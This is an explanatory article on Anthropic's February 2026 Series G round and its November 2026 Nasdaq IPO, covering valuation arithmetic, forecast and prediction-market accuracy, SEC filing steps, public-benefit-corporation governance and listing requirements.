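# Anthropic's stock-market listing: what was expected after the $380 billion Series G round and what a public-benefit corporation had to do

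## The Series G round and the company that was expected to list

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Its seven co-founders include the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which outsiders can buy the shares on an exchange without the company's invitation.

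In February 2026, investors put another $30 billion into Anthropic, which was still private, at a valuation of $380 billion. Newspapers and analysts began to guess when it would go public. It was also unclear how a stock-market listing would fit with Anthropic's status as a public-benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors have to weigh other things besides shareholders' profit.

### The February round

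Private companies raise money in rounds by selling new shares to investors they choose, and they customarily letter the rounds in order. Anthropic (2026) announced its Series G, led by GIC and Coatue, on 12 February. D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led the round, and about thirty other institutions took part. The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* identifies GIC as Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Coatue as a US investment firm and MGX as a technology fund based in Abu Dhabi. GIC had also invested in the previous round, the $13 billion Series F, and GIC (2026) described its new purchase as building on that "significant investment".

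Anthropic's $30 billion Series G was the second-largest private funding round at the time, after OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025, according to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*. The $30 billion included part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced.

The $380 billion is a "post-money" valuation, which means that it counts the cash the investors have just put in:

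$380 billion after the round − $30 billion of new money = $350 billion before it.

The same figures give the new investors' stake, 30 ÷ 380, or a little under 8% of the company. A valuation of this kind comes from a negotiation with a few dozen buyers and stays fixed until the next round. In its next round, in late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at $965 billion, again "including the investment", as Bloomberg put it in *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Without the new money, the company was valued at $900 billion, up from $380 billion in February.

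The February investors had bought into a company that mostly sold AI to businesses. Anthropic had earned its first revenue less than three years earlier. By February, its customers included eight of the ten largest US companies on the Fortune list, and more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. Its coding tool, Claude Code, had opened to the general public in May 2025 and accounted for more than a sixth of sales.

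Anthropic stated those sales as "run-rate revenue" of $14 billion. A run rate takes revenue over a short recent period and stretches it to a year. The usual method, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) explained, is to multiply the latest month by twelve:

about $1.17 billion in one month × 12 = $14 billion a year.

Anthropic had not taken in $14 billion, but it would if every month for a year were as good as the latest one. *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*, published by The Next Web, likewise describes a run rate as an unaudited snapshot.

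That warning about run rates is fair, but Anthropic's February figure turned out to be too low. A run rate of $14 billion implies $3.5 billion a quarter. Actual revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, on preliminary figures, more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Sales kept climbing, and the run rate passed $30 billion in early April, $47 billion in May and $65 billion by the end of July.

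Investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its run-rate revenue in February ($380 billion ÷ $14 billion) and about 21 times in May ($965 billion ÷ $47 billion). The valuation rose to about two and a half times its February level, but revenue grew faster, so the multiple fell. Forecasting in February what Anthropic would be worth at its listing therefore depended mainly on forecasting its revenue, which was unusually hard to predict.

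### Why a company with $30 billion would want an IPO

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, says in its guidance that companies go public to raise capital, let owners and employees sell their stock more easily, buy other businesses with shares, attract and pay staff, and gain prestige. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *The IPO* (2023), calls raising money the most common reason, since a company that has registered its shares can sell them to all kinds of investors, including small savers.

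On 4 June Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that the cost of training AI models was driving companies like Anthropic to the public market, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*. A developer pays for months of work on a very large number of chips before a model earns anything, then pays for more chips to run the model for customers. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute".

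Anthropic's IPO filing in October included $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended filing a week later showed compute commitments of $895.4 billion. The second figure is presumably larger because leases are only one kind of commitment. The Series G would cover about 3% of the amended total.

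A good objection to this story is that Anthropic was not short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. It could also still raise money privately, and had taken in $95 billion from private investors between February and May. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion at about the same time through a private placement, a sale to selected investors outside the public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

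Private investors were willing to fund Anthropic, so a lack of private money doesn't explain why it listed. The stronger argument for listing is that the company would need more capital in the years ahead. Even $131 billion is only about 15% of $895 billion. The rest has to come from future revenue or future investors, and a listed company can raise more on the market without having to court a new group of private funds each time. The SEC also refers to broadening "opportunities for future access to capital".

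Another reason to list was that employees could sell their shares more easily. AI companies pay their staff partly in stock, which is hard to turn into money while a company is private because there is no open market for it. Fortune (2026) cited SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, where roughly 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each after it went public in June. Fortune also reported a worry at Anthropic that money might come before the mission. Dario Amodei had warned that AI could concentrate wealth in few hands, and all seven co-founders had committed to giving away 80% of their wealth.

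Early investors gain from a listing in the same way, since they can sell at a price set by a market. But they and other existing holders sold few shares in the offering itself. Of the 980 million shares on sale, Anthropic issued about 956 million and existing holders sold fewer than 24 million, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026), so 97.6% of the offering was new money for the company. Existing holders usually have to wait anyway, because the banks that run an IPO ask them to sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time. Even so, the split fits Daniela Amodei's account better than the idea that insiders wanted to sell their shares and leave.

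A company can also buy another with its own stock instead of cash, and the seller will accept the stock more readily if it has a public price and is easy to sell. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could pay $15 billion for a business by issuing new shares equal to 1% of those it already has, and keep its cash for buying chips.

But an IPO takes time and money, and afterwards the company must follow the SEC's reporting rules for as long as it stays public. Santa Clara University lists the drawbacks of being public: the company's books are open to scrutiny, its accounting costs rise, it loses some flexibility in running the business, and its valuation moves with the market. Anthropic's February valuation had held for three months, but once its shares were listed, the valuation changed within hours. The shares, which it had sold at $83, opened at $111.50 on the first day and reached $114.99,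 which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

A daily share price could cause more trouble for Anthropic than for most companies, because Anthropic says it will sometimes put safety ahead of sales, and shareholders who watch the price every day may object. Critics told NPR that the listing would test this commitment.

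### The public-benefit corporation and the Trust

Two arrangements are supposed to protect that commitment. Both appear on the first page of the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks to investors. The prospectus is the main part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes with the SEC before an IPO.

A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. Anthropic, a Delaware PBC, states its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

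That phrase does not contain the word "safety" or set a measurable threshold. It also makes the development of advanced AI part of the purpose, so a director can claim to be serving the public benefit by voting either to build a more powerful model or to wait. Whether either claim holds depends on the meaning of "responsible", which the balancing duty leaves the directors to decide.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through its own class of stock, which pays nothing. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

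### From February to November 2026

- 12 February: Anthropic announced the Series G, $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.
- Late May: It raised $65 billion more, in its Series H, at $965 billion.
- 1 June: It sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, saw a chance for it to leapfrog OpenAI to the stock market. Anthropic (2026) said only that the draft "gives us the option to go public".
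- 26 October: It filed the registration statement publicly. Anthropic's notice of the filing (2026) named Nasdaq as the exchange and "ANT" as the symbol, but gave no price and no number of shares.
- Early November: It amended the filing to add its third-quarter results.
- 10 November: It proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, or about $1.3 trillion for the company, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026).
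- 18 November: The SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic set the price at $83, above its own range. That valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).
- 19 November: Trading began on Nasdaq, and the shares ended the day 17% above the offer price. The $81.3 billion that the offering raised beat the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June.

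## Forecasting when Anthropic would list, and at what value

On 2 December 2025, ten weeks before the Series G round, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for an IPO that "could come as soon as 2026". Nusca (2025), in *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*, noted that the firm had worked on the IPOs of Google, LinkedIn and Lyft. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had not "made any decisions about when or even whether to go public". A spokesperson gave Reuters much the same answer, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI*.

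The report and Anthropic's reply could both be true, because lawyers can spend a year putting a company's contracts and share classes in order before its board chooses a date, and the board may never choose one. But only the report was useful for forecasting. A company doesn't usually pay for IPO lawyers unless it is seriously considering a listing, whereas Anthropic's reply would have been true whether it listed the following spring or never.

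### The February forecasts

Anthropic's press release on the Series G, nearly 1,000 words long, did not contain the word "IPO" (Oreskovic, 2026). Reuters reported that the listing could come "as early as this year" (summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Raises $30 Billion at $380 Billion Valuation, Eyes IPO This Year*), and Quartz wrote "possibly later this year". The New York Times reported a listing within 12 to 18 months, which would be February to August 2027 if counted from the Series G.

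Trading began on 19 November 2026, a little over nine months after the round and twelve weeks before that window opened. The newspaper was right if "within" set only an outer limit, but it is fairer to score its forecast as too late, because anyone who planned around it would have expected a listing in 2027.

In the newspaper's defence, its forecast could be proved wrong. "As early as this year" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so a listing in 2028 would not have contradicted it. Nearly every report about Anthropic's plans in 2026 took this form ("as soon as October", "as soon as the end of this month"), which makes the reports look more accurate than they were.

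### Renaissance Capital's three names

On 22 December 2025, before the Series G, the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital named OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX as potential big-name IPOs of 2026 in its *IPO Outlook* (2025). In February, O'Brien's Associated Press story, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026), quoted the firm's Angelo Bochanis on the same three companies: "These are the three biggest names that could go public this year."

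*Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) reports that SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 April, filed publicly on 20 May and began trading on 12 June. Anthropic followed in November.

OpenAI has not listed, though it submitted a confidential draft on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, according to Rolfes's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for the data firm PitchBook. By 8 September Renaissance Capital (2026) expected a fall listing from Anthropic "and possibly OpenAI". On 18 November Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not announced IPO plans. Anthropic's first trade came 24 days after its public filing. At that pace, even a public filing on 6 December would bring OpenAI to market on 30 December, so a 2026 listing now looks very unlikely.

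Two out of three is a decent score, though a forecast that something "could" happen is hard to get wrong. Renaissance's forecast of the money raised was more specific, and it was far too low. In December the firm expected 200 to 230 IPOs in 2026 to raise between $40 billion and $60 billion. SpaceX alone raised $75 billion in its initial sale. By early September the year's total was $146 billion, or $71 billion without SpaceX, which was still above the range. Renaissance Capital's *US Fall Preview 2026* (2026) then raised the full-year forecast to $275 billion while keeping the number of IPOs at 200.

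Renaissance was about right on the number of listings but wrong by a factor of at least four and a half on the amount raised. The December figures make sense only if the firm did not really expect its three giants to list in 2026, or expected them to raise far less than they did. Readers in February could easily have mistaken its list of candidates for a forecast.

### How the date moved

About six weeks after the New York Times gave its window, other outlets reported different timing. On 27 March Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported that the company had held early talks with Wall Street banks, and that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were likely candidates for the main roles. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO* gave similar timing. By May the New York Times was also reporting a fall target. The Bloomberg and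 PYMNTS reports were close, as the public filing came in October and the listing in November.

The main change since February was in the business itself. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than doubled between the Series G and early April, and by late May it was more than three times the February figure. Rolfes's note also cites a projected second-quarter operating profit of $559 million, although that excludes the cost of paying staff in stock. A company that wants to sell shares would prefer to do so while its finances look this strong.

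In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round while, as Fortune (2026) put it, "quietly working on public market preparations". It submitted its confidential draft within days of announcing the round. Anthropic presumably saw the round as a step towards an IPO rather than a reason to delay one, because it gave the bankers a recent price, just under $1 trillion, to start from.

Most commentators attributed the hurry to competition. Bochanis said in February that whichever company listed first would have "an opportunity to raise even more money" and a boost to its public image. When Anthropic filed in June, Wedbush Securities analysts, quoted in Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026), called it a "race to reach public markets". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* saw less advantage in going first, because Wall Street already knew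 Anthropic and OpenAI well, and OpenAI would probably have published its own filing by the time Anthropic set a price, allowing investors to compare the two.

OpenAI had not published one, so investors had to judge Anthropic without it. Being first was therefore worth somewhat more than Axios expected. But the race doesn't explain the date well, because OpenAI was in the same race, was considering the same banks and filed its draft a week later, and it is still private. The two companies also differed in growth. Rolfes put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in early June and OpenAI's at between $25 billion and $33 billion. A comparison of two companies can't settle the matter, but it suggests revenue was the main reason the listing came in 2026 and not in 2027.

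After the confidential filing, forecasts of the listing date went from too late to too early. Axios calculated that Anthropic could list in mid-August if it moved as fast as SpaceX. On 21 August, *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the public filing could come as soon as the end of that month. It came eight weeks after that. In September The Wall Street Journal reported a plan to list in November, which was correct.

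The SpaceX comparison went wrong at one particular stage:

| Company | Confidential draft to public filing | Public filing to first trade |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 49 days | 23 days |
| Anthropic | 147 days | 24 days |

The public stage took almost exactly as long for both companies. All of Anthropic's extra time went into the confidential stage, when the SEC's staff and the company exchange comments privately. Rolfes had warned of this in June, estimating that the SEC's comments could add 60 to 90 days if the draft did not cleanly settle questions such as founder control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would move a listing from the end of August to late October or November. The SEC's comments could therefore explain the delay, but so could a decision by Anthropic to wait for its third-quarter results.

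### What the prediction markets got right

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Kalshi and Polymarket both ran contracts on the date of Anthropic's IPO. Kalshi's paid out once the company had confirmed an IPO, which meant that the SEC had declared the filing effective, the offering had a price, or an exchange had assigned a ticker symbol. Polymarket's paid out when the shares opened for trading, normally a day or two later.

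Armani compared the prices on 24 June:

| Event | Kalshi | Polymarket | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic by 30 September | 60% | 21% | No |
| Anthropic by 31 December | 89% | 74% | Yes |
| OpenAI by 30 September | 24% | 15% | No |
| OpenAI by 31 December | 64% | 53% | No announced plans by 18 November |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On the two Anthropic contracts:

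Polymarket: (0.21² + 0.26²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.06

Kalshi: (0.60² + 0.11²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.19

Polymarket was much more accurate overall, but only because of the September contract, and Kalshi came closer on the December one. Two contracts are too few to show that either market is generally more accurate. But the rules can't explain a 39-point gap, because the two events are normally only days apart. Armani attributed the gap to real uncertainty about whether the listing would come before or after 30 September.

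Some of the prices were also unreliable. Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?* (2026) lists Kalshi's last prices on 12 June as 93% for an IPO before 1 December and 86% for one before 1 March 2027. These can't both be accurate probabilities, because any IPO before December is also before March. Traders had put only about $600 into the March contract, so its last price was probably out of date.

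The same list shows traders' most expensive mistake about the date. They gave an IPO before 1 November an 88% chance, but the SEC did not declare the filing effective until 18 November. The contract presumably lost, even though Anthropic had announced its ticker symbol in October. Confirming a ticker apparently doesn't satisfy Kalshi's rules, because its SpaceX contract went on trading for weeks after SpaceX's public filing confirmed one. An 88% forecast should fail about one time in eight, so one failure doesn't discredit the market.

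Traders also bet on whether OpenAI or Anthropic would go public first. On 19 March, Kalshi's prices were 59% for OpenAI and 44% for Anthropic, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will OpenAI or Anthropic IPO first?* (2026). The prices add up to more than 100% because the two contracts trade separately. In the week after Anthropic's confidential filing, the prices were 76% for Anthropic and 29% for OpenAI, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Or Dario Amodei's Anthropic*. Traders had the order wrong in March, when Anthropic's talks with banks were not yet public, but had it right by June.

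### Which signals deserved attention

The confidential filing was the best single clue that Anthropic would list before OpenAI, as the jump in Kalshi's prices suggests, but it was a much worse clue to the date. Traders took it as evidence that Anthropic was serious about listing and, briefly, that it would list soon. The contract on an IPO before 1 September rose from 5% to 36% on the day of the filing, then fell back to 19% by 12 June.

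A confidential filing does not commit a company to listing. OpenAI also submitted a draft to the SEC in June, yet Polymarket's odds of an OpenAI listing in 2026 fell from 71% to 53% between 2 and 24 June. A company can leave a confidential draft unused, and few outsiders will know why. A public filing is stronger evidence of a coming listing because it shows the company's accounts to competitors and customers, which a company is unlikely to do months before it means to sell shares. SpaceX's confidential filing did not move the odds on either market, since traders already had them at 72% to 74%, but its public filing raised both to about 97%.

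Anthropic hired lawyers about eleven months before the listing and was talking to banks about eight months before it. These earlier signs were useful because there was little other evidence at the time. They made a 2026 listing plausible but weren't enough to predict the month.

All of this early news came from people the newspapers did not name. These sources were reliable about things that had already happened, such as the hiring of Wilson Sonsini and the first meetings with bankers, but less reliable about dates. Someone working on the deal would know whether the company had hired a law firm, but Anthropic had probably not chosen an IPO date by February, so nobody could have known it.

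Anthropic's own statements never helped forecasters. In December it said it had not decided whether to list, and in June it said the proposed offering would "depend on market conditions and other factors". US securities law limits how much a company may promote its shares before registering them, so a company about to list has good reason to sound like one with no plans to.

### From $380 billion to $1.5 trillion

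The forecasts of value were wrong by larger amounts, partly because Anthropic's value was changing so quickly. Investors had valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025. The Series G doubled that figure five months later, and the May round, less than four months after that, valued Anthropic at two and a half times the Series G figure. In May Anthropic also passed OpenAI, which had reported in March that it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

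Rolfes tried to work out in June what would have to be true for $965 billion to be a fair price. The method runs backwards from the price to the cash that the business must one day produce. It assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. With a free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $135 billion in 2030, the sum is roughly:

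$135 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = $1.5 trillion in 2030

$1.5 trillion ÷ 1.12⁴ ≈ $950 billion in 2026

To produce that much cash, Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at least seven times its run rate in June. Rolfes considered this possible but not the most likely outcome. The note's central case valued the company at $550 billion to $875 billion, less than private investors had just paid. The pessimistic case was $180 billion to $290 billion, and the optimistic case was $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion.

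The IPO valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, near the top of the note's optimistic case. The note estimated what the shares were worth, not what people would pay for them, so the IPO price doesn't refute it. On its assumptions, though, investors who bought at $83 needed almost everything to go well, with revenue of at least $400 billion in 2030 and more than 40% of it left over as free cash flow.

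Anthropic's bankers went higher, telling potential investors before the public filing that the offering could value the company at about $2 trillion, the New York Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the conversations. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* repeated the figure and reported that the IPO could raise more than $100 billion. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, and the separate private placement brought the total past $100 billion. Bloomberg had reported a more modest expectation in August, that Anthropic would match or beat SpaceX's record, and this proved correct, at least for the initial sale. SpaceX's total later rose to $85.7 billion when its banks used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

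The $2 trillion figure deserved suspicion from the start because its sources were anonymous and bankers who sound out buyers have a reason to open high. Conditions also worsened before the sale. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) described volatile markets and investors who wondered whether valuations had risen too far too fast, and Technopolis News mentioned the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a further blow to confidence. These factors may explain part of the gap between the bankers' figure and the price.

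By August, the bankers' $2 trillion figure could be checked against what private investors had paid, which was about 27 times run-rate revenue in February and about 21 times in May. Applied to the run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, those multiples give about $1.8 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Reaching $2 trillion required either a multiple of 31 or several more months of very fast growth. Both of the lower estimates would have been closer to the IPO price than the bankers' figure.

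## Filing with the regulator and qualifying for Nasdaq

A company can't legally sell shares to the American public until a registration statement covering them has taken effect. Anthropic's took effect on 18 November 2026, 170 days after the company submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. The filing was officially public for only the last 23 of those days.

A company of Anthropic's size must first prepare three years of audited income and cash-flow statements and two years of audited balance sheets for its filing. Its auditor must follow the standards for listed companies, which are stricter than those for private ones, so start-ups often need earlier years audited again. Anthropic did not say when its audits would end, but they had to cover 2023, 2024 and 2025.

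### The confidential draft

Most companies now submit the first draft of their registration statement to the SEC confidentially. The SEC's staff nearly always want changes, and companies prefer to make them in private. A company can also abandon the listing without having made its accounts public. Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep its draft from OpenAI, which could otherwise have spent the summer studying Anthropic's costs. A company that goes ahead with the listing must eventually publish its earlier drafts too.

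Congress created this right in 2012 for smaller companies only. The SEC's staff extended it to all companies in 2017 and widened it again in March 2025, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*.

SEC lawyers and accountants read the draft and send back numbered comments, usually after about four weeks. The company replies by letter and submits a revised draft, and this repeats until the SEC staff have no more comments. The staff check whether the disclosure is complete and clear, not whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of the S-1 carries a warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that telling investors otherwise is a crime.

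AI Tool Briefing expected the filing to become public within 30 to 60 days, but it took 147. The SEC's comments and Anthropic's replies should help explain why. The SEC releases such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a filing takes effect, which for Anthropic is 17 December. If the letters continued into October, the SEC's questions probably delayed the listing, but if they ended in August, Anthropic was waiting for something else.

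### What Anthropic could say in the meantime

A company may not offer its shares to the general public before it files publicly, and the SEC treats almost anything that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing, so this restriction applied to Anthropic until 26 October. The company could still talk privately with large institutional investors and announce products to customers in the usual way, as it did with its Opus 5.5 model in September.

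On 1 June, Anthropic published a short notice under the SEC's Rule 135, which lets a company disclose only basic facts about a planned offering. The notice included the company's name, the type of security, and statements that Anthropic had submitted a draft, that it had not set a price or number of shares, and that the notice was not an offer. It didn't mention revenue or Claude, and it didn't name any banks because Rule 135 doesn't allow that. By 26 October, the company had filed publicly and a looser rule applied, so it could name Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the banks to contact for a prospectus.

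Companies that say too much publicly before an IPO can face a delay, and people who buy the shares may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the whole interview to its prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What Anthropic could then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft | Publish the Rule 135 notice |
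| 26 October | Public Form S-1 | Offer shares through the preliminary prospectus, but not sell them |
| 10 November | Price range | Start the roadshow and collect provisional orders |
| 18 November | Effectiveness | Set the price and sell |
| 19 November | First trade | Leave the price to the market |
| 20 November | Closing | Collect the money |

### The leak to Reuters

On 28 September, four weeks before the public filing, Reuters published details of the draft prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026) reported the company's revenue, losses and computing commitments. A second Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), covered the founders' voting power and executive pay, including nearly $18 million for Dario Amodei in 2025. Reuters did not identify its source, and Anthropic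 declined to comment on either story.

Anthropic had little choice but to let other people explain its figures, because a company that argues in the press about its own finances before filing risks making an illegal offer. Those people didn't always explain them well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, told Fortune's readers that the company was burning cash and "losing $42 billion last year". But roughly $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the estimated value of financing that might turn into shares, as Wang had explained, and Anthropic had not spent it. The operating loss of about $8 billion is a much better guide to what the business was losing.

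The leaked draft also went out of date quickly. It showed $518 billion of future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, but the amended filing five weeks later listed $895.4 billion in compute commitments. The two categories may not match exactly, but anyone relying on the leak would have badly underestimated Anthropic's commitments.

The leak did not visibly harm the sale, which priced above its range seven weeks later. It arguably helped ordinary investors, who got some of the figures a month earlier than the company intended.

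In November, a copy of the filing sent to bankers listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, and Anthropic told the bankers that the figures were inaccurate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026). The official terms, 825 million shares at $70 to $78, came out within a day of that report.

### From the public filing to the first trade

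A company must file publicly at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which executives and bankers present it to large investors. The wait gives everyone else time to read the filing before the selling starts. Anthropic launched its roadshow on 10 November (Anthropic, 2026), 15 days after its public filing and the earliest date the rule allowed. Reuters had reported that the listing would probably come after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November, between the filing and the roadshow.

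The first public version of the filing left the price and number of shares blank, and its latest accounts ran to 30 June. The SEC won't declare an IPO filing effective if its latest accounts are 135 days old or more, an age these would reach on 12 November. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and still had to complete the 15-day wait and a roadshow of about a week, so it needed third-quarter figures. It added them in its first amendment, on 2 November, along with what Rijo describes as new text on AI safety.

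Anthropic added the price range in its second amendment, on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The SEC's staff expect the range to be a genuine estimate and object if its width exceeds 20% of the top price; Anthropic's was about 10%.

By law, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing. Companies rarely want this because they may not have set a price by then. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 therefore has a standard paragraph that postpones the date until the SEC acts. Once investors have placed their orders, the company asks the SEC to declare the filing effective at a chosen time, which for Anthropic was on 18 November.

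On the same day, Anthropic filed a second, much shorter registration statement, which took effect immediately (Anthropic, 2026). Companies can use such a filing to add shares at the last minute without another review. Anthropic presumably needed it because the offering had grown from 825 million to 980 million shares during the roadshow.

### The reliefs Anthropic could not use

US law makes listing easier for an "emerging growth company", meaning one with revenue below $1.235 billion in its last full year. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and did not tick that box on the cover of its S-1. It would have qualified a year earlier, because its 2024 revenue was a little under $400 million, based on Nolan's figure of 1,088% growth in 2025. It would still have lost the status at the end of 2025, because a company loses it at the end of the year in which its revenue passes the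 limit.

| Requirement | Emerging growth company | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Audited income statements in the S-1 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Executives whose pay it must set out | Usually 3 | Usually 5, with an explanation of its pay policy |
| Advisory shareholder votes on pay | None | Required |
| New accounting standards | May follow the later dates for private companies | Must follow the dates for public companies |
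| Auditor's opinion on internal controls | None for up to five years | From the second annual report |

The pay votes will change little, since they don't bind the board and the co-founders' special share has just over half the votes. The audit of internal controls, the checks that make a company's accounts reliable, matters more. These controls include rules on who may sign a contract and how it gets into the books. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must assess the controls every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion on them. A newly listed company can leave both the assessment and the opinion out of its first annual report. Under the current rules, Anthropic's auditor would first report on the controls for 2027, in early 2028.

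Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, so it can easily afford the auditor's fee. Documenting and testing its controls is harder because its revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Anthropic has to publish it.

Anthropic may still get most of these reliefs. Under current rules, a company can become a "large accelerated filer", the category with the fullest duties, after 12 months of reporting to the SEC if outside investors hold at least $700 million of its shares. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising those thresholds to 60 months and $2 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* notes that every newly listed company would then have five years of lighter duties, whatever its size. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes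 to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* lists exemption from pay votes and shorter pay disclosure among the benefits. Anthropic's first auditor's opinion on its controls could then be due in early 2032 instead of early 2028.

The law professor Georgiev (2026) urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. About 81% of the US companies in the SEC's own analysis would get lighter disclosure by default, whereas Congress had meant the emerging-growth reliefs to be a temporary "on-ramp". Georgiev's letter refers to two traditional reasons for giving a company lighter requirements, that it is small or that it is new. Anthropic is new, but at $1.5 trillion it can afford an audit of its controls, and its investors have more to lose than most if those controls are poor. In September, the law firm Cahill wrote in *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* that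 the SEC had not issued final rules but would probably do so promptly.

### Getting onto Nasdaq

Registration allows a company to sell its shares, but the exchange decides separately whether to list them. Anthropic applied to the Nasdaq Global Select Market, the highest of Nasdaq's three tiers. Under Nasdaq's listing rules, a company must pass one of four financial tests:

- **Earnings:** at least $11 million of pre-tax profit over three years, with no loss in any of them.
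- **Cash flow:** at least $27.5 million over three years, positive in each, plus a market value of $550 million and revenue of $110 million.
- **Revenue:** a market value of $850 million and revenue of $90 million in the last year.
- **Assets:** a market value of $160 million, total assets of $80 million and stockholders' equity of $55 million.

Anthropic's losses ruled out the earnings test, but it passed the revenue test with about 50 times the necessary sales and more than 1,700 times the necessary market value. Nasdaq also requires a share price of at least $4. To ensure a working market, it requires at least 1.25 million freely tradable shares in public hands, worth at least $45 million, and either 450 holders of at least 100 shares each or 2,200 holders in all. An offering of a billion shares would easily meet these requirements.

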